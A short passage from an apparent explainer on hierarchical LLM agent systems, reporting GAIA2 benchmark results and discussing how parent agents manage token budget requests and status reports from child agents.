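Feng and colleagues tested their system on GAIA2, where conditions change while the agent works. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded on 55.5% of tasks, compared with 44.5% for a single agent, and cost 36% less per task. When they took tools away from child agents partway through, 92% of the runs recovered. They didn't test budget requests separately, so the gains may come mostly from changes to tools and tasks.

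Each request for more budget uses one of the parent's turns, so the parent has to limit how often its children can make them. A child deeper in the tree may also have to wait while its parent requests more from the root. The parent can apply the continuation rule to each request, as it would to any running child.

A child that reports failure early leaves unused tokens for another attempt. A permit researcher that stops after 20,000 tokens, for example, frees 40,000. But the forecasting experiments by Lin and colleagues showed that children are bad at judging when to stop, so the parent's software shouldn't wait for a child to report failure. It can ask the child for a status report as soon as the forecast exceeds the grant, while there are still enough tokens left to write one.
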